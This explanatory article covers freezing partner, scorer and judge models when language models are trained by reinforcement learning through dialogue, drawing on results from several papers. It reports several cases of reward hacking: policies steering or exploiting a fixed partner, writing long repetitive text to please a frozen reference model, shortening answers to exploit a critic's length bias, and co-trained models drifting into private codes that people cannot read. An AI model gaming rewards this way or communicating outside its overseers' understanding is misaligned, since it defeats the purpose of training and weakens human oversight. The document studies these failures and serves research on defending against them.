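# Holding the partner model fixed when a language model is trained through dialogue

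## How a trained model can earn reward through its partner

Reinforcement learning trains a language model, called the policy, on its own attempts. Each complete attempt, or rollout, receives a score, called the reward, and an update to the policy's weights makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest cases a program computes the reward, for instance by comparing the policy's answer to a math problem with the known solution. In dialogue, a second model, called the partner, may write some of the turns or grade the conversation. The reward then depends on both models, and a change in either can raise it.

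*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the training as a loop in which the policy generates rollouts, other models or programs assess them, and an update follows. A common update rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a small group of rollouts for each task, subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The update then makes tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) more probable if they come from above-average rollouts and less probable if they come from below-average ones.

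### The partner's jobs

The partner's simplest role is to answer questions. In a game of twenty questions, the policy asks about a secret object that the partner knows, and earns a reward for guessing it correctly. A partner can also act as a user simulator, playing the human side of a whole conversation. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a travel-booking exercise where the policy has to draw out a simulated customer's preferences before it recommends a trip.

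Some partners continue the policy's own text. The method in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) cuts off the policy's reasoning partway and passes the fragment to a "receiver" model. The policy earns a reward if the receiver gets from there to the right answer, since that success suggests the fragment was good.

Other partners evaluate the conversation without taking part in it. Some are scorers. For example, when a support assistant asks a caller which printer they own, a scorer reads the transcript with and without the caller's reply, and the assistant's reward is how much the reply raises the probability the scorer gives to the correct repair. Others are judges, which read the exchange and return a verdict. In a telesales task in *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a separate model grades each sales call, partly turn by turn but mostly on its outcome.

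### Three ways for the reward to rise

Write $\theta$ for the policy's weights, $\phi$ for the weights of a partner that speaks, and $\psi$ for the weights of a partner that scores or judges. Training tries to raise the average reward

$$J(\theta,\phi,\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi_\theta,\,\mu_\phi)}\big[R_\psi(\tau)\big]$$

where $\tau$ is a dialogue that the policy $\pi_\theta$ and the speaking partner $\mu_\phi$ write between them, and $R_\psi(\tau)$ is the reward for it. If a program checks the result, $\psi$ drops out.

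An early objective of this form appears in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). A questioner has to identify a picture that only an answerer can see. The paper jointly trains the questioner, the answerer, and a small network that makes the questioner's guess, using one objective that covers the weights of all three. Because the two bots share a goal, the paper treats them as a single "meta-agent", and from that standpoint it doesn't matter whose weights produced a gain. It starts to matter when someone wants to use the questioner with another answerer, such as a person.

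A rise in $J$ can have three causes. The policy may act better, for example by asking questions that rule out more possibilities. The partner's or scorer's weights may change, so that the same policy earns more reward. Or the policy may choose words that happen to draw favourable replies or high marks from a particular partner or scorer, even though that model's weights haven't changed.

Recommendation systems raise a similar worry. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers a system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can improve its score by predicting better or by shifting its users towards people whose clicks are easier to predict. The paper describes the second method as cheating in many cases, including news recommendation: "the algorithm changed the task rather than solving it as intended".

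The picture-guessing game gives a clear example of a partner that changed during training. In a toy version with 64 possible images, each a combination of shape, colour and style, the questioner had to report two of the three attributes. In pilot runs, an answerer with at least 64 symbols learned to ignore the question and send the whole image as one symbol. The questioner still had to learn the code, but it no longer had to ask sensible questions. It asked real questions again only when the researchers limited the answerer to four symbols, too few to describe the entire image even over two rounds.

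Researchers soon argued about whether such results were comparable. In *Large-Scale Answerer in Questioner's Mind for Visual Dialog Question Generation*, Lee, Gao and colleagues (2019) distinguish a variant that tunes only the questioner and keeps the answerer fixed from one that tunes both. They cite earlier reports that tuning both is "unfair", because one aim of the work is a questioner that can talk with people, and that tuning both makes good scores much easier to get. They therefore argue for comparing their method with the matching variant.

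The damage from a changing scorer is harder to notice. If $\psi$ drifts so that every dialogue scores 0.1 higher, GRPO subtracts the increase along with the group average. The policy update is unaffected, but the reward curve still rises. If the drift favours some dialogues over others, it also changes which behaviour the update reinforces.

Steering is the hardest of the three to identify, because it changes $\theta$ just as real improvement does, and $J$ doesn't distinguish between them. Sometimes steering is the task itself. In one exercise from Qian and colleagues' collection, the policy must persuade a simulated user, and success is measured by the change in the user's attitude. The gain reflects skill if it carries over to other partners, as it would with an argument that persuades most listeners, and exploitation if it depends on a phrase that sways only one simulator.

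### What freezing does

Freezing the partner means holding $\phi$ and $\psi$ at their starting values for the whole run. $J$ then depends only on $\theta$, so changes in the partner cannot raise it. A temporary freeze is not enough. In the toy picture game, the two bots took turns updating, each staying fixed while the other trained, and both had changed by the end.

Besta and colleagues say that a reward model that stays fixed gives the policy a "stationary reward objective". Freezing keeps the objective from changing, but the objective may still reward the wrong thing, and the policy has the whole training run to learn where it does. For example, a simulated user that gives in too easily when training starts will still do so when it ends.

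Wang and colleagues measure this with the static-counterpart mismatch, which is a policy's average reward with the frozen partner it trained against minus its average reward with partners it didn't train with. In their negotiation task, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against a frozen model of the same size closed a deal in 86.5% of games with that partner, but in 43.1% and 52.3% of games with two stronger models it hadn't trained with. The stronger models may be harder to deal with, so exploitation may not explain the whole drop. The result still shows that a policy's score with its frozen partner can badly overstate how it will do with others.

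### Loss masking is a weaker guarantee

Many training set-ups use loss masking, which resembles freezing the partner and often accompanies it. The partner's turns stay in the transcript, so the policy can read and respond to them, but their tokens don't count toward the training loss. *MIMESIS* (2026) keeps its user simulator fixed while the policy trains and excludes the simulated user's words from the policy's loss.

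When the two models have separate weights, the mask follows from the mathematics. The gradient of $J$ with respect to $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R_\psi(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

where $a_t$ is the policy's turn $t$ and $h_t$ the conversation before it. The partner's turns contribute no term, because their probabilities do not depend on $\theta$. Masking is therefore just the correct way to train the policy, and whether the partner moves is a separate decision. Wang and colleagues mask each model's tokens out of the other's loss while training both.

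When a single set of weights plays both parts under different prompts, however, the partner's weights are also $\theta$, and the relevant quantity is $J(\theta,\theta,\psi)$. Its full gradient has a second sum, over the partner's turns, which would push the partner towards replies that raise the reward. Masking removes that sum but cannot hold the partner fixed, because the step that improves the policy's turns changes the weights both roles share. Discussing concurrent work with one shared model, Wang and colleagues write that "a gradient step for one role alters the other's behavior".

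To first order, a small step $\Delta$ in the shared weights changes the average reward by

$$\partial_1 J\cdot\Delta+\partial_2 J\cdot\Delta$$

where $\partial_1$ tracks the weights in their role as policy and $\partial_2$ the same weights in their role as partner. With masking, the update picks $\Delta$ to make the first term positive. The second term is a side effect and may have either sign. The partner could become more helpful, more obstructive or merely vaguer, and no part of the loss corrects it.

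Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, train a model in this position. The model answers a question, argues against its own answer under a different prompt, then rules on the objection and gives a final answer. Only the answering turns enter the loss. The paper argues that because objecting never earns a reward, the objector cannot learn to raise weaker objections. That is right about learning from reward, but the objector still changes with every update, so its objections could weaken by accident, and the paper tests for this.

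### Putting the old partner back

The test is simple: save the partner's original weights, and after training let the trained policy work with them again. An invented example shows the arithmetic. An asker and an answerer play a guessing game, and both train. They begin at 50% correct and end at 80%. With the original answerer back in its seat, the trained asker scores 52%. Leaving out the scorer, and using 0 and 1 for weights before and after training, the rise splits into

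$$\underbrace{J(\theta_1,\phi_0)-J(\theta_0,\phi_0)}_{52-50\,=\,2}+\underbrace{J(\theta_1,\phi_1)-J(\theta_1,\phi_0)}_{80-52\,=\,28}$$

Only 2 of the 30 points came from the asker, and the other 28 came from its partner, the answerer. Freezing the answerer would have made the 28-point term zero, because $\phi_1$ and $\phi_0$ would be the same weights.

A gain that came from the partner has two possible explanations, and the remaining combination, the original asker with the trained answerer, helps to tell them apart. If that pair scores 78%, the answerer has become good at answering, and even an untrained asker benefits. If it scores 51%, neither trained model performs well without the other, and the two have probably settled on a private code. In both cases the asker has gained almost nothing on its own, which is what matters to anyone planning to use it with other partners.

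Abbasloo and Cheng worried that final answers might have improved because the model's objections to itself had become worse. To test this, they used the frozen starting checkpoint to raise the objections and measured how often the trained model settled on the right answer after the challenge, over a fixed set of 327 questions. Qwen3-8B, an open model, scored 60.5% before training. After training, it scored 73.4% against its own current objections and 73.2% against those of the starting checkpoint, so 12.7 of the 12.9 points gained remained. Gemma-2 9B, another open model, rose from 30.9% to 57.7%, with the same score after training against either objector. In these runs, a weaker objector explains essentially none of the gain, although the mask alone could not have guaranteed that.

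The same check works on a scorer if the final dialogues are rescored with the original $\psi$. The check cannot detect steering, because a policy that has learned its original partner's habits will do well when that partner is restored. A policy trained against a frozen partner passes automatically, since its partner never changed. Detecting gains from steering requires a held-out partner that was not used in training.

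### A frozen partner is not a KL anchor

Many runs contain another frozen model, which is easy to mistake for a frozen partner. This is the reference model, a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. Its usual job is to anchor a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty charges the policy for moving its token probabilities away from the copy's, so that training maximises

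$$J(\theta,\phi,\psi)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

with $\beta$ setting the price. In this job the reference model does not speak to the policy or judge how well the task went. It limits how far $\theta$ can travel, which makes elaborate steering more expensive but does the same to any real improvement that requires a large change in behaviour. It puts no limit on $\phi$ or $\psi$ when those weights belong to other models.

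A training run can penalise a model for straying from a frozen reference model without giving it a fixed partner, and vice versa. Wang and colleagues penalise each of their two models for straying from its own initial checkpoint, but both keep training, so neither has a fixed partner. Qian and colleagues train against an outside user simulator and drop the KL penalty, partly to encourage exploration. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses the same frozen copy to anchor the penalty and to score the policy's clarifying questions. Knowing that a run "used a frozen reference model" is therefore not enough to tell whether its reward was free to drift.

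## The case for a fixed partner: a score the trained model cannot move

Li and colleagues, who use one frozen copy as both anchor and scorer, give the most direct argument for keeping a scorer fixed. Their method, CIGAsk, trains a model to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. It rewards each question according to a model's estimate of how much the reply helps towards the right answer. Two contemporary methods, IGPO and InfoPO, use the policy itself to make this estimate. Li and colleagues object that the policy's estimates change with every update, so the same question and reply can receive different rewards early and late in training. A frozen scorer keeps the reward the same for the whole run.

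### From an ambiguous query to a reward

The main experiments use PACIFIC, a dataset of questions about company accounts in which about one query in six is ambiguous. For example, a table lists tax items for 2018 and 2019, and the user asks for the operating loss carryforward without naming a year. The policy, an open 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, can answer, ask a clarifying question or reason privately. After initial fine-tuning on about 1,300 sample conversations, it still never asked for clarification on the test queries.

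The policy may ask up to three questions before its final answer ends the dialogue, and a fixed user simulator replies to each one. Li and colleagues use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as the simulator and tell it what the user meant, here the figure for the end of 2019. They instruct it not to state amounts or percentages, which keeps it from giving away the answer. It should supply only the detail that the policy asked about, and push back if the question is vague. A model that asked for "more context" got back a rephrasing of the original question and gave a wrong total. The trained policy asked which period the user meant, learned the year and answered correctly.

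Two parts of the reward need no model. For the first, a program scores the final answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct one (F1). The second uses the dataset's labels, which mark each query as ambiguous or clear. The policy gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, and loses 0.3 for answering one without asking or for asking about a clear one.

The part that does need a model is the counterfactual information gain of each question:

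$$\mathrm{IG}_t=\log P_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid h_{\le t})-\log P_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid h_{\le t}\setminus u_t)$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct answer from the dataset, $h_{\le t}$ is the conversation up to and including the user's reply $u_t$, and $h_{\le t}\setminus u_t$ is the same conversation without that reply. $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the frozen reference model assigns to the correct answer. Both versions include the policy's question, so the difference measures what the reply added.

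The gain is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of information, and a gain of one nat means that the probability has been multiplied by about 2.7. Li and colleagues clip the gain to between −0.5 and 2.0 nats and multiply it by 0.3, so the reward ranges from −0.15 to 0.6. This reward applies to the question itself, whereas the reward for the final answer applies to the whole rollout. Before each update, the method standardises the question rewards among the five rollouts for the same query. This largely cancels the factor of 0.3, so the clipping matters more.

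### What a drifting scorer would pay for

An invented example shows why it matters that the scorer stays fixed. Suppose the scorer gives the correct figure a probability of 0.20 without a reply. A good question, such as which year the user means, brings a reply that raises the probability to 0.60, while the reply to a vague question raises it only to 0.22. Now suppose the scorer's weights change, and the probability without a reply falls to 0.05 while the other two stay the same.

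| Question and scorer | Without reply | With reply | Gain in nats | Reward after clipping and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good question, original scorer | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| Vague question, original scorer | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Good question, drifted scorer | 0.05 | 0.60 | 2.48 | 0.60 |
| Vague question, drifted scorer | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.48 | 0.44 |

The vague question now scores higher than the good question did before, although neither the question nor the reply has changed. A policy that scores itself could drift this way without anything resembling reward hacking. As it learns to wait for a reply before answering an ambiguous query, it may well assign less probability to any particular answer when the reply is missing.

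Standardising within the group would cancel the extra 1.39 nats that both questions gain from the same drifted scorer, but clipping prevents this. With a starting probability of 0.05, any reply that lifts the correct answer above about 0.37 reaches the ceiling of 2.0 nats, so the policy gets the same reward for a question that settles the answer as for one that leaves it in doubt. The scorer may also drift unevenly. The no-reply version still contains the policy's question, so the scorer could become less confident after vague questions but not after good ones. The vague question would then get a higher reward than the good one, 1.48 nats against 1.10.

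### Letting the policy score its own questions

Li and colleagues repeated the training with the current policy in place of the frozen scorer, keeping everything else the same. They also ran a version with no information-gain reward for comparison.

| Source of the information-gain reward | F1 | F1 where the policy asked | Ambiguous queries clarified | Clear queries clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
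| Frozen reference model | .795 | .768 | .873 | .260 |
| Current policy | .607 | .359 | .233 | .098 |
| None | .744 | .700 | .763 | .167 |

The policy that scored itself asked about fewer than a quarter of the ambiguous queries, and when it asked, its answers were poor. Its final F1 was barely above the .581 of the fine-tuned starting model, which asked no questions. It also did worse than the policy trained without an information-gain reward, so in this experiment using a score the model could move was worse than leaving that reward out.

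With the frozen scorer, the mean training reward rose from .62 over the first 100 steps to .78 over steps 200 to 300. With the current policy as scorer, it rose only from .47 to .53. These levels are not strictly comparable because they come from different scorers. If the policy had learned to exploit its own shifting estimates, its reward should have climbed while its answers got worse, but the reward hardly rose. The result is better evidence that a live scorer gives a poor, shifting signal than that policies successfully exploit one.

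GRPO also makes exploitation that looks deliberate less likely. It treats each reward as a constant, so the update does not directly push the weights towards more generous scoring. Any change in the scorer is a side effect, as it is when one model plays both speaking parts.

Every figure in the comparison comes from a single random seed. Reinforcement learning runs sometimes fail because of the seed, and the one poor run could be such a failure. Li and colleagues also don't measure the drift directly. They could do so by scoring a fixed set of dialogues with successive checkpoints of the policy and checking whether the scores for vague questions rose.

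Other experiments give the same idea mixed support. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a frozen encoder with one that changes along with the model being trained. The encoder produces numerical summaries of text that are used to adjust the reward. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, the trained model won 90.8% of comparisons with the frozen encoder and 87.1% with the changing one. The gap is much smaller than in CIGAsk.

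A live scorer can also work, even when the policy scores itself. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained models to play twenty questions and rewarded each question by how much it raised the current policy's probability for the secret word. Their 4-billion-parameter model found the word in 33.7% of test games, against 24.4% for a model trained only on the outcome. They did not test a frozen scorer, so we don't know whether one would have done better.

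Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a frozen scorer to train agents that search through documents. After each search or page visit, a frozen copy of the initial policy estimates the probability of the correct answer, and the change in that estimate determines the reward for the step. They freeze the scorer so that its estimates stay stable across updates and it does not become another learned reward model, a reason similar to the one Li and colleagues give.

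Tao and colleagues also varied which checkpoint they froze. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions with a fixed document collection, a 4-billion-parameter agent scored 30.0 without the extra reward, 35.6 with the initial checkpoint as scorer and 36.1 with a checkpoint from step 200. The choice of checkpoint made little difference. Since both scorers stayed fixed while the agent trained, the comparison cannot show whether a continuously changing scorer would have done worse.

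### A frozen readout for marking exams

In *EDIT* (2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue more pointedly that freezing the partner model is a defence against gaming the score. They train a model to mark students' exam answers against an official marking scheme. The model reasons step by step before giving a mark, and the reward is meant to discourage its reasoning from straying far from the correct mark.

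To follow the reasoning, the method interrupts it after each step, appends the opening words of a final verdict and reads the probabilities that a model gives to each possible mark. Their weighted average is the expected mark, $\hat m_k$, after step $k$. With $m^*$ for the correct mark, $M$ for the maximum and $T$ for the number of steps, the penalty is

$$r_{\text{shape}}=-\frac{1}{M}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\;|\hat m_k-m^*|-\beta\big)$$

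where $\beta$ is a tolerance that lets the grader consider other marks without a charge. Suppose that an answer deserves 3 marks out of 4, and the expected mark after three steps runs 2.8, 1.5, 2.9. With the tolerance of 0.75 that Wu and colleagues use for biology, only the middle step counts, and it exceeds the tolerance by 0.75. Averaging over three steps and dividing by four gives a penalty of 0.0625, which the weight of 0.3 reduces to about 0.02. A final mark that is wrong by one costs 0.25, so the penalty mostly separates rollouts that end on the same mark.

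The probabilities come from a frozen copy of the grader, saved after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues give "non-gameability" as one reason, because a grader that supplied its own probabilities could lower the penalty by changing them instead of marking more faithfully. They also want the probabilities to come from a competent grader, which the fine-tuned copy already is.

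The concern is plausible because the readout is computed from the probabilities of mark tokens, and the reward for correct final marks trains those same tokens, so a live readout would be bound to move. But *EDIT* also uses GRPO, which does not push the readout towards smaller penalties, so any gaming would have to arise indirectly. Wu and colleagues argue that the frozen readout cannot be gamed, but they do not demonstrate this, since none of the experiments replaces it with a live one.

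If the trained grader came to reason very differently from the frozen copy, the copy's expectations would no longer describe it. To test for this, Wu and colleagues took 200 marking attempts on biology answers and compared the two models' probabilities for each mark after every step. The mean KL divergence from the frozen copy was 0.026 for the grader trained with the penalty and 0.064 for one trained with plain GRPO from the same starting point. For a choice between two marks, 0.026 is roughly the distance between a 50–50 split and a 61–39 split, and 0.064 between 50–50 and 68–32. The plain GRPO grader also moved further from the copy in the later steps of its reasoning.

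The frozen readout thus remained a fair description of the trained grader. But it is harder to say how much freezing mattered, because a live readout that had moved so little would have produced much the same penalties. The live readout might have moved further if it had supplied the reward, and only a run that used it that way would show whether it does.

The penalty helped a little. Over three seeds, it raised agreement with human examiners on unseen biology questions by 0.021 compared with plain GRPO, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the confidence interval excluded zero. On history questions the gain was 0.012, and the interval included zero. These runs compare a frozen readout with no readout, so they are better evidence for the penalty than for freezing the readout.

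### A fixed score can still rise for the wrong reasons

Scoring questions with a frozen model's likelihoods predates CIGAsk. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to ask about a user's preferences before helping with an everyday task such as choosing a recipe. GPT-4 first wrote an ideal response using a description of the user. The model being trained then held ten conversations with a simulated user given the same description, and the researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal response most probable. They always computed this probability with the original model, from before any fine-tuning.

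Each round started from the original model and fine-tuned it on the selected questions, with the simulated user's answers masked out of the loss. The policy that generated the conversations therefore changed each round, while the scorer and the user simulator stayed fixed. *STaR-GATE* scored the conversation as a whole, and CIGAsk later applied a similar measure to each reply.

One of the paper's variations shows that a fixed score can miss a decline in the policy's answers. The full method trains the policy on both its questions and its final responses, so that it remembers how to answer. When Andukuri and colleagues left the responses out of training, the probability of the ideal response still rose from round to round. But GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the policy's actual responses less and less often, because the policy had forgotten how to answer and kept asking questions. The frozen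 scorer's input included the conversation but not the policy's final responses, so the score could not reflect this decline.

Another problem with the score is that some of its rise was not due to learning about the particular user. In a control in the same paper, Andukuri and colleagues had the simulated user answer as a different, randomly chosen person, which should have made the answers far less useful. The scores were much lower, but they still rose with training. The researchers attribute this to overlap between the invented people; for example, one person's love of cooking may help to predict the ideal response for another.

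The danger grows when the frozen model rates the policy's own text. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a policy that earned its main reward when a program confirmed that a response met the user's explicit constraints, plus a bonus if a frozen reference model also assigned the response a high probability. Although the reference model's weights never changed, the policy learned to score higher by writing long, repetitive text that the model could easily predict. The average log-probability per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, while rated quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of two-token sequences that were not repeats dropped from 0.713 to 0.177.

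CIGAsk is better protected because its scorer rates the dataset's correct answer, which the policy cannot rewrite. The policy can change only the conversation around that answer, so it has fewer ways to inflate its reward. A misleading question could still do so, because the question also appears in the version scored without the user's reply. Suppose the policy asks "Do you mean 2018?" when the user means 2019. The question might lower the frozen scorer's probability for the correct figure from 0.20 to 0.05, and the user's correction might then raise it to 0.60. The policy would earn 2.0 nats, the maximum after clipping, while a neutral question that reached the same 0.60 would earn 1.10. Clipping limits this bonus but does not remove it, and Li and colleagues' ablations do not test for it.

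*TRACE* guards against a related problem, in which an agent collects reward by adding pointless steps. It measures how far the correct answer's average log-probability falls short of zero, adds a small constant and calls the result the gap $d_k$ after step $k$. The basic reward for the next step is

$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

so a step that halves the gap earns $\log 2$. Added over a whole rollout, these rewards depend only on the first and last gaps, and a detour that ends where it began earns nothing overall. The version that Tao and colleagues actually train with spreads credit over three steps, because a search often pays off only when the agent opens a page it found. This gives up some of the exact cancellation.

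A model in training can also exploit a fixed scorer's systematic errors. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a network, called a critic, to predict whether a solution to a math problem would turn out correct. They then froze it and used it as the only reward. Among equally correct solutions to the same problem, the critic tended to score longer ones lower. A policy trained on the raw score shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps and almost stopped reasoning.

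Correcting the score for length helped only temporarily. Accuracy on a 2026 mathematics competition reached 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak of a policy trained on true labels, but every such run later declined as the policy exploited the remaining length bias. The team then replaced the score with a pass or fail at a fixed threshold, so the policy gained nothing by raising the score of a solution that already passed. Training became stable, and accuracy averaged 41.1% over four tests, compared with 41.8% for training on true labels and 40.0% before training.

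In the stable runs, the critic did not get measurably worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones after 310 steps of training against it. It got significantly worse in only one run, where the policy had begun to write solutions that almost never finished, a kind of text the critic had not learned to judge. Like the KL check in *EDIT*, this suggests that a frozen scorer can remain valid for a whole run if the policy stays close to the kind of text the scorer has learned to judge. *Unlocking the Critic* kept the policy close by changing how it used the score. Freezing the critic was not enough, because it was also frozen in the runs that failed.

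### The simulated user has to be good as well

A frozen scorer can measure only the reply to the policy's question. If a simulated user gives the wrong reply to a good question, the scorer will correctly score the reply as unhelpful, and the policy will receive little reward for the question.

Li and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-4o with two smaller open models, both also fixed and given the same information about the user's intent. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the simulator, F1 fell only from .795 to .783, and F1 on the queries where the policy asked fell from .768 to .752. With the 3-billion-parameter version, these scores fell to .677 and .536, and the policy clarified only 46.2% of the ambiguous queries, down from 87.3%.

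A manual check of eight ambiguous cases suggests a reason for the drop. The 7-billion-parameter simulator's reply matched the user's intent in all eight, while the smaller simulator's matched in only one. Eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the difference is large. In one case, the smaller simulator was asked which expense the user meant and named research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. Such a reply lowers the reward for a sensible question and also leads the policy towards a wrong final answer, so the lower reward may not account for the whole drop. CIGAsk therefore does not depend on GPT-4o in particular, as long as the simulator can convey what the user meant.

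*STaR-GATE* tested its trained model with simulated users that were not used in training. Andukuri and colleagues trained the model with a single simulated user, played by the open model Mixtral 8x7B. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 72% of tasks. The figure was 65% when Mistral 7B played the user at test time, and with Gemma 7B it peaked at 62%, after one round.

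The policy kept most of its advantage over an even split when Mistral 7B played the user, and about half when Gemma 7B did, so it had learned more than the habits of one simulator. The drop could mean that the policy had partly adapted to Mixtral, or that the smaller models were worse at playing a user. The experiment does not separate these explanations or show whether the skill carries over to human users. Andukuri and colleagues recommend training with several simulated users, which would expose the policy to more variety even if all of them stayed frozen.

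## The case for a fixed partner: keeping a language others can follow

Freezing the partner can also keep the policy's language understandable to people and other models. Under co-training, which updates the policy and its partner in the same run, the two can develop a private code, as the bots in the toy picture game did. Researchers call it "language drift" when models that started with human language move away from it.

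A simple naming game shows why the reward doesn't prevent it. A speaker names an object and a listener tries to pick it out. Write $s(w\mid c)$ for the probability that the speaker uses word $w$ for object $c$, and $r(c\mid w)$ for the probability that the listener picks $c$ after that word. If object $c$ comes up with probability $p(c)$, their average success is

$$J(s,r)=\sum_c p(c)\sum_w s(w\mid c)\,r(c\mid w)$$

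If the speaker and the listener both swap "cat" and "dog", the reward stays the same. With five objects and five words, 5! = 120 codes work perfectly, and only one of them is English. Models that have learned from human text start near the English code, but nothing in the reward keeps them there. If the listener is frozen, a speaker that swaps the two words loses reward at once, because the listener still picks the dog when the word is "dog". This ties the speaker to the listener's reading of English, including any words the listener misreads.

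### Negotiators and translators

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained models to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each side knows only its own values for the items, which add up to 10 points, and both score zero if they fail to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people, trained a small network to imitate them, and then improved it by reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of itself. They froze the copy because updating both models "led to divergence from human language".

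They give no figures or examples for that divergence. They also used a second safeguard besides freezing the partner, following every four reinforcement learning updates with one on the human dialogues, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the frozen partner from the effect of the human data.

The trained negotiator could still converse with people, but its tactics worked better against the frozen copy. It averaged 7.1 points to the copy's 4.2. Against people, it averaged 4.3 points to their 5.0 and reached a deal in 67.3% of negotiations, compared with 76.5% for the model that only imitated humans. The reward-trained models had a habit of rephrasing the same demand every turn, which worked on the frozen copy, but people often walked away.

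In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) built a game to measure drift directly. One small model translated French into English, and another translated that English into German. Both first learned to translate from a collection of talks, then played the game with image captions. The French-to-English model earned more reward when its partner gave the correct German caption a higher probability, and the partner learned to produce that caption from whatever English it received. The researchers kept the correct English captions out of training and used them to check whether the messages were still English.

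They scored both translations with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference, on a scale up to 100.

| Training in the game | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the English-to-German model | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with extra rewards for fluent English and for matching the image | 24.75 | 28.08 |

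Training both models improved the German but ruined much of the English. One pair used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test captions where the correct English contained "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, yet the partner correctly wrote "Kind", the German for "child". A partner frozen before the game would not have learned to read "punk" that way.

The table's second row is weaker evidence for freezing than it looks, because the model that writes the English was the one frozen, so its English could not have changed. The case for a fixed partner concerns the opposite arrangement, in which the writer is trained and the reader stays fixed. Lee and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

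### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) compared two kinds of listener in a game where a speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one so that the listener can pick it out. A joint listener learned alongside the speaker, while a fixed listener had learned beforehand from human captions chosen to distinguish the target scene from the other one. People also played the listener's part.

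The paper separates three kinds of drift. In structural drift, the language loses grammar or fluency; one speaker's description just repeated the word "camping". In semantic drift, words no longer fit what they describe; another speaker used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, a sentence can be fluent and true, but the speaker and listener take it to mean something a person would not.

A language model can help detect structural drift by estimating how probable a sentence is. A model that estimates how probable the sentence is given the picture can help detect semantic drift. Pragmatic drift is harder to detect because it depends on what a person would understand. Lazaridou and colleagues estimate it by measuring how much better the joint listener performs than people do.

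The following scores are for the harder pairs of pictures, where guessing gives 0.50. Every speaker that trained on the game trained with a joint listener. The two "rerankers" leave a captioning model unchanged and learn only to choose among 20 of its sentences.

| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on reward alone, with no human language | 0.98 | not tested | 0.50 |
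| Captioning model with no training on the game | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Captioning model, then trained on reward | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Trained on captions and reward together | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Reranker that scores each sentence directly | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Reranker that predicts which picture the listener will pick | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

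The speaker that did best with the listener it was trained alongside was useless to human listeners. Adding a KL penalty restored most of the lost fluency, but people still did worse with the penalized speaker than with the captioning model that had never played the game.

In a further experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture. Every message was therefore fluent and accurate, which ruled out structural and semantic drift. The researchers then let training change more and more of the two models.

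| What reinforcement learning could change | Joint listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| The component that chooses the caption | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| That component and the speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| That component and both models' image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The listener got better at picking the right picture from the speaker's sentences, while people got worse at it. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so people could only guess, but the listener picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair might have taken the sentence to mean a yellow hat, or even a picture with darker pixels.

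A code like this is possible even with only a handful of human captions to choose from. A choice among five captions can carry up to $\log_2 5\approx 2.3$ bits, and identifying one of two pictures takes only one bit. Checking the captions for grammar and accuracy would not reveal the code, because each caption is good English. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) similarly suggests that joint training could stabilise a private code in today's language models, along with the internal distinctions the code expresses.

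Lazaridou and colleagues then retrained four of the speakers with the fixed listener.

| Speaker | People, after training with joint listener | People, after training with fixed listener | Fixed listener, after training with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on reward with a KL penalty | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Trained on captions and reward together | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Direct reranker | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
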